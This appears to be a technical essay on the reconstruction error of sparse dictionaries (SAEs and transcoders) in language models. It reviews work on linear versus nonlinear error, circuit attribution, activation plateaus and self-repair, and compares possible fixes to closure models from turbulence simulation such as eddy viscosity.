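Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which dictionaries find easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation, and they tested it on the rest:

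e ≈ Bx (plus a constant)

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. It explained less for wider dictionaries and for those with more active features. These figures are averages over the vector's coordinates, and Shi and colleagues caution that such an average can differ from the share of total variance explained.

A second regression predicted only the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and explained 70 to 95% of the variance. The weighted sum was a better predictor than the number of active features, the activation's length or the model's own loss. It was also better than token identity, except in the first few layers.

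Surprisingly, a linear probe can predict the error's squared length, and features absent from the dictionary would explain this. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular absent features, each with a unit direction yᵢ and a fixed strength sᵢ when active. Its squared length is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features. If the learned features are perpendicular to the absent ones, a probe equal to the sum of all the vectors sᵢyᵢ has a dot product with the activation that exactly equals this squared length.

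Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error. At the middle layers they studied most closely, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, for a fixed number of active features. Almost all of the improvement came from a reduction in the linear error. At other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

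We can put approximate numbers on this for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fitted curve for its dictionaries with about 60 active features is 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of features. At 16,000 features, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. If the nonlinear error then stays constant, the FVU divides as follows:

| Features | FVU | Linear error that falls with width | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error |
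| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 131,000 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Engels and colleagues interpret the falling part of the error as features missing from the dictionary, because only this part shrinks as dictionaries learn more features. They suggest that the remaining linear error is mostly the dense component and that the dictionary introduces most of the nonlinear error.

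The same pattern holds for individual tokens. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly.

### Are the two parts really different?

Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part of the error from the 16,000-feature dictionary. The new dictionaries left about 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. Features from the linear error were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable than those from the nonlinear error, measured by how well a language model could use a written description of a feature to predict when it would fire.

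These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error consisted largely of ordinary features that the first dictionary had no room for, a second dictionary should do well on it. But the second dictionary left over half the variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the original dictionary on the original activations. Perhaps the missing features are rarer and harder to learn. The result weakly supports a clean division of the error into missing features and everything else.

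Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the layer 20 activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost next-token prediction performance this restored. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more than that.

Since e = x − c and x is a linear function of itself, any part of e that no linear map of x can produce must come from c. This part, the nonlinear error, is therefore the nonlinear part of the reconstruction with its sign reversed. It measures how far the dictionary departs from a linear map, and on its own it is not evidence that the network stores anything nonlinearly.

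The algebra also changes how we should read the replacement experiment, because the reconstruction plus the nonlinear error equals x − Bx. This is a linearly filtered copy of the activation, like the filtered velocity in a large-eddy simulation. Adding the nonlinear error back therefore removes the dictionary's nonlinearity but keeps its linear losses. A comment on the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests that if only the nonlinear error restored a model's behaviour, errors would matter for a "pretty boring" reason, which is that they correct the reconstruction. The proportional result is evidence against this explanation, at least for average prediction at one layer, since the linear error restores its share too.

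Nonlinear error can also come from features missing from the dictionary, not only from the dictionary's mistakes. Suppose a two-dimensional activation always contains exactly one of four equally common features, pointing up, down, left and right, and a dictionary represents all of them perfectly except "down". Its error then consists entirely of the missing feature. The best linear map explains only two-thirds of that error's variance, because any linear map that responds to "down" also treats "up" as a negative amount of "down". The other third counts as nonlinear error. Superposition makes such cases likely, since it packs in more features than a linear map can separate.

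Engels and colleagues checked their interpretation on artificial data built from a real dictionary's reconstructions, where they knew every feature. They hid some features and added noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced error. Their estimates of the two had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the added noise. When they built the data from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The interpretation therefore depends on real features being arranged like the learned ones, which is plausible but unproven.

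O'Neill and colleagues repeated the analysis with dictionaries trained only on medical questions. These dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries, and linear maps predicted less of the remaining error. This fits the view that much of the linear error is absent features, which a dictionary can learn if it has fewer subjects to cover. They also conclude that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn every feature a domain needs. This doesn't follow, because an absent feature can also be part of the nonlinear error, as the four-feature example shows.

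### What a fully trained dictionary can leave out

Better training can remove only some kinds of error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that a dictionary must satisfy at a local minimum of its loss. The analysis uses the ‖z‖₁ penalty and assumes an encoder that always finds the best feature strengths.

When a feature is missing from the dictionary, training could make an existing feature slightly stronger whenever the missing one occurs. This increases the penalty, but it also reduces the error if the two features have similar directions. The missing feature can stay in the error only if the reduction in error is no larger than the increase in penalty.

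Suppose the missing feature occurs on a fraction p of tokens with strength A, independently of the existing feature. Let s be the cosine of the angle between their directions, and δ = λ/2 the amount by which the penalty shrinks a strength. Dorrell's condition then becomes:

−δ/(Ap) ≤ s ≤ δ/(A(1 − p))

With A = 10, δ = 1 and p = 0.01, the limits are −10 and 0.101. A cosine is never below −1, so only the upper limit matters, and the missing feature can stay in the error if the angle is at least about 84°. In thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so this condition is easy to meet.

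The result is different when the missing feature occurs only together with an existing one. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the allowed range shrinks to the single value δ/(A(1 − p)). The directions would match that value only by coincidence, so training mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog feature, even if the two are perpendicular.

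This is a problem for closures, because the features that can most easily stay in the error are those that vary independently of the dictionary's features, which makes them the hardest to predict from the resolved state. For example, the hidden number r in the toy network satisfies the condition no matter how strongly it affects the next layer, because its direction is perpendicular to the dictionary's only direction and its value is independent of the readable number a.

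The condition covers only changes to existing features. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has room for more features, adding one can lower the loss whenever the error on any activation is longer than δ. In the limit, each activation could have its own feature, and the only remaining error would be shrinkage. This is the look-up table that Gao and colleagues described.

Dorrell tested the conditions on a dictionary trained on web text for GPT-2 small. On web text, a related condition on pairs of features held for all 14 million pairs tested, but some pairs violated it on code and on French and German Wikipedia. The clearest violations of the condition on the error also came from code, and involved features that encode formatting or byte-level information in web text but fire on whitespace in code. In these cases, the error contained structure that the existing features could have captured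 if training had included more code.

These violations take little compute to detect and are a warning sign that a dictionary no longer suits its input. Finding none is weaker evidence that the dictionary does suit its input, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked only pairs and limited sets of features. The conditions also do not exactly describe dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, because those use other penalties and imperfect encoders.

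### A component spread over many directions

Even a dictionary with all the right directions can leave out dense structure if it may use only a few of them at a time. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for an activation with two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as a direction for the word "wait". The other is random variation spread evenly over d perpendicular directions. If the dictionary keeps only the k largest strengths, the average share of the spread-out part that it captures is at most:

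(k/d) × (2 ln(2d) + 2)

For k = 60 active features and d = 3,584, the dimension of Gemma 2 9B's activations, the bound is 33%. This bound is loose, and the share calculated directly for Gaussian variation is about 13%. The cue takes only one feature, so the dictionary captures it easily. To capture most of the spread-out part, k would have to grow almost in proportion to d, and the description would no longer be sparse.

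The ‖z‖₁ penalty is even harsher. If the spread-out part has length 10, its typical strength in each of the 3,584 directions is only 0.17, so a penalty that subtracts 1 from every strength removes practically all of it.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, so it does not apply directly to real dictionaries, which have many more directions than dimensions. Extra directions would reduce the error, but Gao and colleagues' experiments on Gaussian noise suggest that the error falls slowly as directions are added. The theorem also does not show whether real activations contain a component spread this evenly.

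Ma and colleagues use the result to explain why supposed "reasoning features" often respond to particular words. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, 45 to 90% of the candidate features activated when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text that involved no reasoning. The experiments suggest how a dictionary could capture a sign of reasoning while leaving out much of the reasoning's content, although they did not measure what was in the error. In the theoretical model, the content is independent of the cue, so a closure could use c to predict that the model is reasoning but not what it is reasoning about.

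### Predictable from the activation is not predictable from the features

The error is always a function of the full activation, since e = x − S(x), so anyone who has x and the dictionary can compute it exactly. Linear predictability means that much of this function is simple. Someone with only c might still be unable to estimate the error, so these results do not establish that it is harmless.

The error can be 100% linear in both the hardest and the easiest case for a closure. In the toy network, a linear map can read r from the full activation, so it predicts the error perfectly and all of the error counts as linear. But a closure cannot tell the rare inputs from the ordinary ones at the first layer, because a contains no information about r there. Uniform shrinkage also gives a perfectly linear error, but it is the easiest case because c determines the error completely.

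A linear rule based on the current features is in fact almost guaranteed to fail on text like the dictionary's training data. Suppose the error tended to point in some direction v whenever feature i was strong. Tilting that feature's decoder direction slightly towards v would then reduce the squared error. Training continues until no such improvement is left, at which point the error is uncorrelated with every feature strength:

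average of zᵢe = 0, for every feature i

The resolved state is a weighted sum of these strengths plus a constant, so it too is uncorrelated with the error. The main exception is shrinkage from a ‖z‖₁ penalty, which leaves a correlation. Any other success in predicting the error has to come from nonlinear rules, such as those that use combinations of features, or from earlier layers and other tokens.

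Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of the 16,000-feature dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the dictionary reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. These reconstructions explained 6 to 10% of the error's variance, while the full activation explained about half. So most of what made the error predictable was information that the readable features did not carry in linear form. The small amount they did explain is still useful, because it means that earlier resolved states contain some information about the current error.

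They found that the layer's own reconstruction explained 50% of the variance of the nonlinear error, but warn that this may mislead because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the reconstruction. In a well-trained dictionary, the correlation between c and the nonlinear error must be cancelled by an opposite correlation with the linear error, so it doesn't help a linear rule predict the total error.

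All of these regressions are linear, so they do not rule out a good nonlinear closure. They are also fitted to the error rather than to the missing term, which could be easier to predict if most of the error has no effect on the next layer.

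## How the dictionary error acts on later layers

Researchers test whether the network uses the error by deleting or changing it in a running network and measuring what happens in later layers. Measuring how predictable the error is cannot answer this question.

### Dictionary errors compared with random changes

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether a dictionary error disturbs a network more than a random change of the same size. Working on one layer of GPT-2 small at a time, he replaced each activation with its reconstruction and, in a separate run, with a random point at the same distance from the original. He measured the change in next-token probabilities from the intact network with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending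 on the layer.

The gap remained when Gurnee corrected for the reconstructions' length, so shrinkage did not explain it. It also remained when he changed only one token in each passage, so it did not come from related errors building up across many tokens. He called the errors "pathological" and suggested that dictionaries make systematic mistakes rather than random ones.

But a completely random direction is a poor comparison, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction lies mostly along those in which they hardly vary. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that moving activations in completely random directions changed GPT-2's output much less than moving them in random directions with the same covariance as real activations. They did not test dictionary errors, but their result suggested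 that any realistic change would look harmful next to Gurnee's random points.

They also reported that moving an activation x towards another real activation had an even larger effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found this comparison flawed because the move also removes part of x. They instead used the difference between two other activations as the direction, so it did not depend on x.

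Most of the gap that Gurnee reported disappeared when measured against this baseline. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the realistic changes caused nearly the same divergence. How closely they matched varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

Gurnee's measurements therefore hold up, but his conclusion that the errors are pathological mostly doesn't. A dictionary error is about as disruptive as a typical difference between activations of the same length. This is only slightly reassuring, because it means the error lies largely in directions that affect later layers. These results are also averages. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random changes each, some were no worse than the random changes and others were far worse.

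A large error can also have little effect on the network's output. Lee and Heimersheim found this with "end-to-end" dictionaries, which are trained to preserve that output rather than the activation. When they moved activations along the direction of such an error, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is about 82.

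By contrast, *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes a compact component of the residual stream whose removal multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which nearly coincide with that component, multiplied the loss by only 2.8.

### How circuit graphs score an error node

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure what the error contributes to a particular behaviour, which an average over ordinary text does not show. They use dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and treat each feature and each dictionary error as a node in a graph of the network's computation. They then keep only the nodes with a large effect on a chosen output.

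In one example, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output of interest, y, is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To score a node by patching, the experimenter runs the network on the first prompt, replaces the node's value with its value from the second prompt, and records the change in y. This gives the exact effect of the replacement, but it requires a separate run for every node.

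Gradient attribution is a faster approximation:

effect on y ≈ (gradient of y at the node) · (new value − old value)

It scores every node at once with two forward runs and one backward run. The gradient with respect to an error node equals the gradient with respect to the whole activation, because x = c + e and a change in e changes x by the same amount.

Since e = x − c, strengthening a feature would reduce the error by the same amount and leave x unchanged, so every feature's gradient would be zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding the error fixed when they compute the features' gradients. This convention is sensible, but it means a graph with separate feature and error nodes is not evidence that the two vary independently.

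Gradients can also give inaccurate estimates of the effects of large changes. In the toy network, each layer adds r² to the readable number a, and the dictionary error is r. When r is 0.3, deleting the error reduces the next a by 0.09. The gradient of r² is 2r, or 0.6, and multiplying this by the error gives an estimated reduction of 0.18, twice the true effect.

The mistake comes from using the gradient at only one point. As r falls from 0.3 to 0, the gradient falls from 0.6 to 0. Its average is 0.3, and multiplying that average by the error gives the right answer. Marks and colleagues use this method, called integrated gradients, for their main results.

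| Method | r = 0.3 | r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the error and measure the change | 0.09 | 4 |
| Gradient at the full activation × error | 0.18 | 8 |
| Gradient at the resolved state × error | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient along the path × error | 0.09 | 4 |

In practice, they average over ten points on the path, including the end where r is 0 but not the end where r is 0.3. For the toy network, this gives 0.081, which is close enough for most purposes.

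Researchers often check gradient attribution by correlating its estimates with the true effects of patching. That check would not reveal the problem here, because estimates that are always twice the true effect correlate perfectly with it. Marks and colleagues report that simple gradients were accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in early layers.

Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep networks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RelP, which halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. Because r² is r times r, halving the gradient would also give exactly 0.09 in the toy network.

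Even exact patching misses some of what an error does, because it measures only differences between two prompts. Suppose r is 0.3 on one prompt and −0.3 on the other. Both values have the same square, so the error adds 0.09 to a on each prompt, and swapping them changes nothing. Similarly, an error that helped a model refuse both a harmful request and its harmless counterpart could get a score of zero. When there is no second prompt, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead, which would reveal such a contribution.

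### Agreement between subject and verb

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that comes next has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

faithfulness = (y of circuit − y with all nodes averaged) / (y of full network − y with all nodes averaged)

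A circuit that performs as well as the full network scores 1. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance, and in Gemma 2 2B about 500 did. But these circuits included error nodes, and removing the ones for the residual stream severely reduced performance, even though the errors in Pythia-70M held only 1 to 15% of the activations' variance, according to an earlier version of the paper by Marks and colleagues. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This difference makes sense because an error in the residual stream can include something missed from any earlier layer, while an error in an MLP's output comes from that MLP alone.

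The errors alone were not enough either. Removing a few important features eliminated the network's performance on the task, even with every error left in place. The network seems to need both its features and its errors to do the task.

One alternative is to use units that leave no error, such as the individual neurons inside the MLPs. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for the same task through these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 200 of them gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP's output vector as "neurons", which required circuits about 100 times larger. However, someone still has to work out what each neuron does.

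In 2025 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked more closely at the error nodes in the Gemma circuit. In sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the most important errors were at the last word. They formed a long chain through the layers to a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. The team suspected that the errors held intermediate steps in computing this feature.

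The faithfulness score can become enormous when the network has little preference for either verb form, because the score's denominator is then close to zero. To avoid this, they first narrowed the 50,538 prompts to the 16,433 on which the network clearly preferred the right form. The average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes then dropped from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

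In the main experiment, the team left all the features in place but replaced the residual stream's errors at the last word with their averages in every layer except the last two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. When the team then reset about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their strengths in the original run, faithfulness rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. Restoring only the plural-subject feature was not enough, and restoring features only at layers 16 and 17 did little.

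This comes close to measuring the missing term, accumulated over several layers. Deleting the errors changed the later resolved states, and undoing that change in a few features repaired most of the damage. On this task, a closure might therefore need to predict only a few dozen feature strengths rather than the thousands of numbers in an error vector.

However, the team copied the correct feature strengths from the original run, so the experiment doesn't show that earlier features could have predicted them. If the restored features already indicate whether the subject is plural, restoring them would also give the network the answer, regardless of the errors' other effects.

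### What the deleted errors may have contained

The team's preferred explanation is that several layers each add part of the plural-subject feature to the residual stream, and the dictionaries capture it only once it is complete. Until then, the parts would remain in the error. That would help explain why restoring features at layers 18 and 19 worked. But restoring one feature should then have been enough, so the team revised the explanation to cover a larger set of features.

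Alternatively, the errors may contain complete features that the dictionaries never learned. The team found this hard to believe, because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have had to miss a feature for something as common as verb agreement. They also noted that the error nodes had stronger links to one another than to readable features. But these links fit either explanation, because the residual stream carries errors forward by default.

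A reader of the study suggested that the errors may only correct the reconstruction, in which case later layers fail without them because their input is unusual.

The team replied that the errors also affect which answer the network gives. When they inserted errors from a prompt that required the other verb form, the network became more likely to choose that form. An error that only kept activations realistic should not favour the other prompt's answer. The reader agreed that this greatly weakened the objection, but pointed out that both effects could be present. He or she suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately on this task.

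The study's other results are mixed, and strange inputs probably explain some of the effect but not all of it. Replacing the errors with zeros should produce stranger activations than replacing them with averages, yet restoring features worked even better with zeros, bringing faithfulness to 1.0 with 100 features. But when the team deleted errors from only a few neighbouring layers and restored nothing, zeros did more damage than averages.

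### Why small errors can fade

A small change to an activation often has almost no effect on a network's output. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated an activation from an early layer of GPT-2 small in a random direction without changing its length. The output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started instead from an artificial activation, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

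Superposition offers a possible explanation. If features have overlapping directions, each active feature also slightly triggers many others, so the network needs some way to ignore these small false signals, such as a threshold. In GPT-2 small, an activation has 768 dimensions, so a random change of length 10 typically shifts the signal for any one feature by about 10/√768, or 0.36. With a threshold of 1, almost no inactive feature would switch on. A change of the same length along one feature's direction would shift that feature's signal by 10 and switch it on.

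This would explain why the direction of an error matters so much. An error made up of small mistakes on thousands of features could disappear within a few layers, while an equally long error from one missing feature could change the output. The explanation is still uncertain. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that networks may simply behave oddly on unusual activations, and Heimersheim became less confident in the original evidence about sensitive directions after the work with Lee.

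Later studies support some of this picture. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes stronger resistance to small changes in some directions than in others. The plateaus also become more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement, as we would expect if each layer removes some of the disturbance. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a network's MLPs are exactly linear, so the small linear effects of small changes don't fully explain the plateaus.

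Fading at one layer is compatible with errors compounding in a replacement model, because a replacement model adds a new error at every layer.

Plateaus can also make gradient attribution underestimate the effect of the dictionary error, the opposite of what happens in the toy network. A real activation is near the centre of its plateau, where the gradient is close to zero. If the error is long enough that deleting it moves the activation past the plateau's edge, the output could change a great deal despite the small gradient.

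We also can't assume that a reconstruction has a plateau of its own. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built from dictionary features. Reconstructions may have them, because they use combinations of features that really occurred. If they don't, the network will be more sensitive to small changes around c than around x, and a closure that leaves small mistakes in the resolved state may do more damage than the plateau around x would suggest.

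### Self-repair and what deletion understates

Networks can also compensate for larger changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which removing one attention layer caused another to partly make up for its absence. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token (the token's score before it is converted into a probability). Without compensation, replacing the head's output with an unrelated one should lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this compensation self-repair.

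Researchers found self-repair in several families of models on general text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a useful attention head sometimes improved the prediction, because the self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some of this comes from normalisation, which divides the activation by a measure of its length. If removing a head shortens the activation, normalisation enlarges everything that remains. For example, suppose the logit is 15 and removing the head makes the scaling 2% stronger:

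change in logit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

When a model component is deleted, the rescaling by the next normalisation has alone made up more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Deleting a dictionary error should have a similar side effect. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations they replace, so the next normalisation would enlarge them by about 11%.

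*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components already oppose a signal in the intact network, so the remaining repair need not come from dormant backups that switch on. Suppose a signal adds 0.5 to the output and a later neuron subtracts 0.6 times the signal, or 0.3. Deleting the signal removes both the addition and the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.2, and it looks as if something has repaired the other 0.3.

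They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models by changing the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to it. Of those 68, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the tasks and measurements differ.

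Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply more widely. The straight-line relationship held only within the signal's natural range, and the response levelled off beyond it.

Steady opposition of this kind would help a closure, because a simple linear rule could capture it. But it also means that an error can affect the next layer much more than its effect on the final output suggests. If a later layer cancels most of a large error, deleting that error will barely change the output. The cancellation might fail on an unusual prompt, and the same error could then have its full effect.

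These studies removed attention heads, layers and neurons rather than dictionary errors, but the AI Safety Camp results fit the same pattern. Deleting errors from a few neighbouring early layers usually left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1, while deleting them from layers 11 to 18 together reduced it to about 0.3. The team mention self-repair as one reason to be cautious about the smaller effects.

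## Closures that treat the error as friction, a constant or noise

The simplest closures replace the effect of the unresolved part with something generic, such as extra friction, a fixed amount or a random draw, sized so that the averages come out right. They do not model what the unresolved part contains. Turbulence research began with friction, which remains popular because it is robust and takes little computation.

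### Small eddies as friction

Friction in a gas comes from molecules moving between neighbouring layers that flow at different speeds. Molecules from the slower layer slow the faster one, and molecules from the faster layer speed up the slower one. A molecule travels a tiny distance between collisions, so the exchange depends only on how steeply the speed changes at that spot.

Joseph Boussinesq applied the same reasoning to eddies in work he presented in 1872 and published in 1877. He concluded that the averaged flow obeys the ordinary equations of motion, but with a much larger viscosity that depends on how agitated the flow is. Schmitt (2007), in *About Boussinesq’s turbulent viscosity hypothesis*, recounts that Boussinesq reached this conclusion partly because he mistakenly dropped the correlations between velocity components, which are the unknown term a closure has to model. He proposed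 his closure more than twenty years before Osborne Reynolds wrote down the equation that requires one.

In modern notation, the closure for the subgrid stress τ is:

τ = −2 ν_t S

Here S is the resolved strain rate, a table of how quickly the resolved velocity changes from place to place, and ν_t is the eddy viscosity. The formula covers only the part of τ that does not act like a pressure.

The easiest choice is the same ν_t everywhere, but the simulation then simply describes a thicker fluid. Lecture notes from the University of Iowa, IIHR's *LES models 1* (2021), call this unsuccessful in practice. Joseph Smagorinsky's formula of 1963 lets the viscosity vary:

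ν_t = (c_s Δ)² |S|

Δ is the filter width, |S| is the overall size of the strain rate, and c_s is a constant. A viscosity has the units of a length times a velocity. The largest unresolved eddies are about Δ across, and the resolved velocity changes by roughly Δ|S| over that distance, so the product of this length and velocity is a natural guess for the viscosity. Friction is then strong where the resolved flow is strongly sheared and zero where it is uniform.

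### How Lilly found the constant

In 1967 Douglas Lilly derived c_s without looking at the stress at all. He assumed that Δ lies in the range of sizes where eddies only pass energy down, well below the scale at which energy enters the flow and well above the scale at which viscosity turns it into heat. On average, the energy that crosses Δ must then equal the energy that ends up as heat, at a rate ε. With Smagorinsky's formula, the average transfer is:

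ε = (c_s Δ)² ⟨|S|³⟩

Andrey Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence predicts how much energy eddies of each size contain. Adding up the contributions of all eddies larger than Δ gives the average squared strain rate:

⟨|S|²⟩ = (3/2) c_K ε^(2/3) (π/Δ)^(4/3)

The Kolmogorov constant c_K is about 1.6 in experiments. If we approximate ⟨|S|³⟩ by ⟨|S|²⟩ to the power 3/2 and substitute it into the first equation, both ε and Δ cancel:

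c_s = (1/π) (3c_K/2)^(−3/4) ≈ 0.165

So the same constant should work for any filter width in this range and any rate of energy supply. Meneveau (2010), in *Turbulence*, reports that simulations of uniform turbulence with roughly this value lose energy at very realistic rates, and that the distribution of energy over eddy sizes is realistic except close to the filter width.

The derivation assumes that the small eddies are in balance with the large ones. This assumption fails where a flow changes suddenly, such as where turbulent air hits the front edge of a wing. Some closures therefore track the energy of the unresolved eddies as an extra variable with its own equation, which gives them a simple form of memory.

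### Right on average, wrong at each point

Lilly's condition fixes only the average energy drain. At each point, Smagorinsky's formula gives a drain of (c_s Δ)²|S|³, which is never negative, so the model cannot produce backscatter.

Suppose the resolved strain rate is the same at ten points. At each of six points, the small eddies take 3 units of energy from the large ones, and at each of the other four they give back 2. The net drain is 18 − 8 = 10 units, or 1 per point. An eddy viscosity calibrated to this total drains 1 unit at every point. It gets the total right but the value at every point wrong, including the sign at four of them.

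A negative viscosity at those four points would return the energy, but it would also amplify any small disturbance. When researchers let the viscosity coefficient change sign from place to place, their simulations became unstable, and they had to average the coefficient or set its negative values to zero.

Schmitt measured how well the basic assumption holds. If the stress really is a multiple of the strain rate, the two tables of numbers point in the same direction, and we can check this with the equivalent of a cosine:

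ρ = |R : S| / (‖R‖ ‖S‖)

R is the stress without its pressure-like part, and R : S is the sum of the products of matching entries. A perfect match gives ρ = 1, and Schmitt counts anything above 0.86, which corresponds to an angle of 30°, as approximate agreement. He computed ρ for simulated flows along walls, a flow past a square cylinder and measurements of a jet, and found that the assumption almost never held. In a flow between two concentric pipes, the mean strain rate was zero at one radius but the stress was not, and no viscosity, however large, can produce a stress where the strain rate is zero.

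These tests used the stress from Reynolds averaging, which includes all turbulent fluctuations, so the figures do not transfer directly to large-eddy simulation. But both have the same underlying weakness. The largest unresolved eddies are nearly as big as the smallest resolved ones, whereas molecules in a gas move in steps far shorter than the distances over which the gas's speed changes.

Eddy viscosity models still predict mean velocities well in simple flows. Schmitt explains that in a plain shear flow only one component of the stress matters much for the mean velocity, so large errors in the others have little effect on it. The models predict the strength of the fluctuations less well, and in complex flows even the mean can be qualitatively wrong. They also do not predict rare extremes, which matter when designing buildings to withstand strong winds.

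### The same closures for a dictionary

Nobody appears to have fitted any of these closures to the missing term m of a language model. But researchers have tried several of the corresponding replacements for the error e, usually for other reasons.

Running the next layer on the reconstruction alone amounts to the zero closure, m = 0. Every spliced-loss measurement tests this closure, and the GPT-4 result shows that it can raise the loss substantially even at a single layer.

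**Adding the average error** to the dictionary's output should change almost nothing on ordinary text, because training adjusts the dictionary's offset b until the average error is zero. The average over a narrower set of prompts can still differ from zero, and in some of the AI Safety Camp experiments, using averages did less damage than using zeros. The constants that Ameisen and colleagues add to their replacement model are the recorded error on one prompt, not an estimate of it.

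The average error can differ from the average of the missing term m. In the toy network, each layer adds r² to a readable number a, and the dictionary misses r. The average error is zero there, but the average of m is not. Anyone who wants a constant closure should therefore fit it to m directly.

Rescaling the reconstruction is the closest counterpart to friction. It treats the missing part as a fixed multiple of the resolved state, so the next layer receives sc instead of the reconstruction c, where s is a constant. Friction would shrink the reconstruction (s below 1), but Gemma Scope reconstructions are already shorter than the activations, and matching their length would take an s of about 1.11.

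O'Neill and colleagues found that the best factor is close to 1, so neither direction helps much. We should expect this if training leaves the error uncorrelated with the reconstruction. But the missing term m is not constrained this way, so it could still contain a part proportional to c.

**A linear function of the input.** Here there is direct evidence, from transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path that bypasses the features:

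f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

TopK keeps the k largest feature strengths. W₂ and W_skip start at zero and b₂ starts at the MLP's average output, so a skip transcoder begins training as a constant closure. It learns everything else as a correction to that constant.

The linear path considerably reduced the loss added by substitution. With 32 active features in Pythia-160M, substituting an ordinary transcoder raised the next-token loss by 1.23%, and a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. The skip transcoder's features were at least as easy to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 0.53% with a skip transcoder and 1.60% with a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) builds on skip transcoders for the same reason.

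However, W_skip takes the whole activation x as input, including everything the features miss. A strict closure could use only the features, and a linear path from them would add nothing, because W₂ can already produce any linear function of them. The improvement must therefore come from information in x that the active features do not carry in linear form, or from better features that the linear path makes possible.

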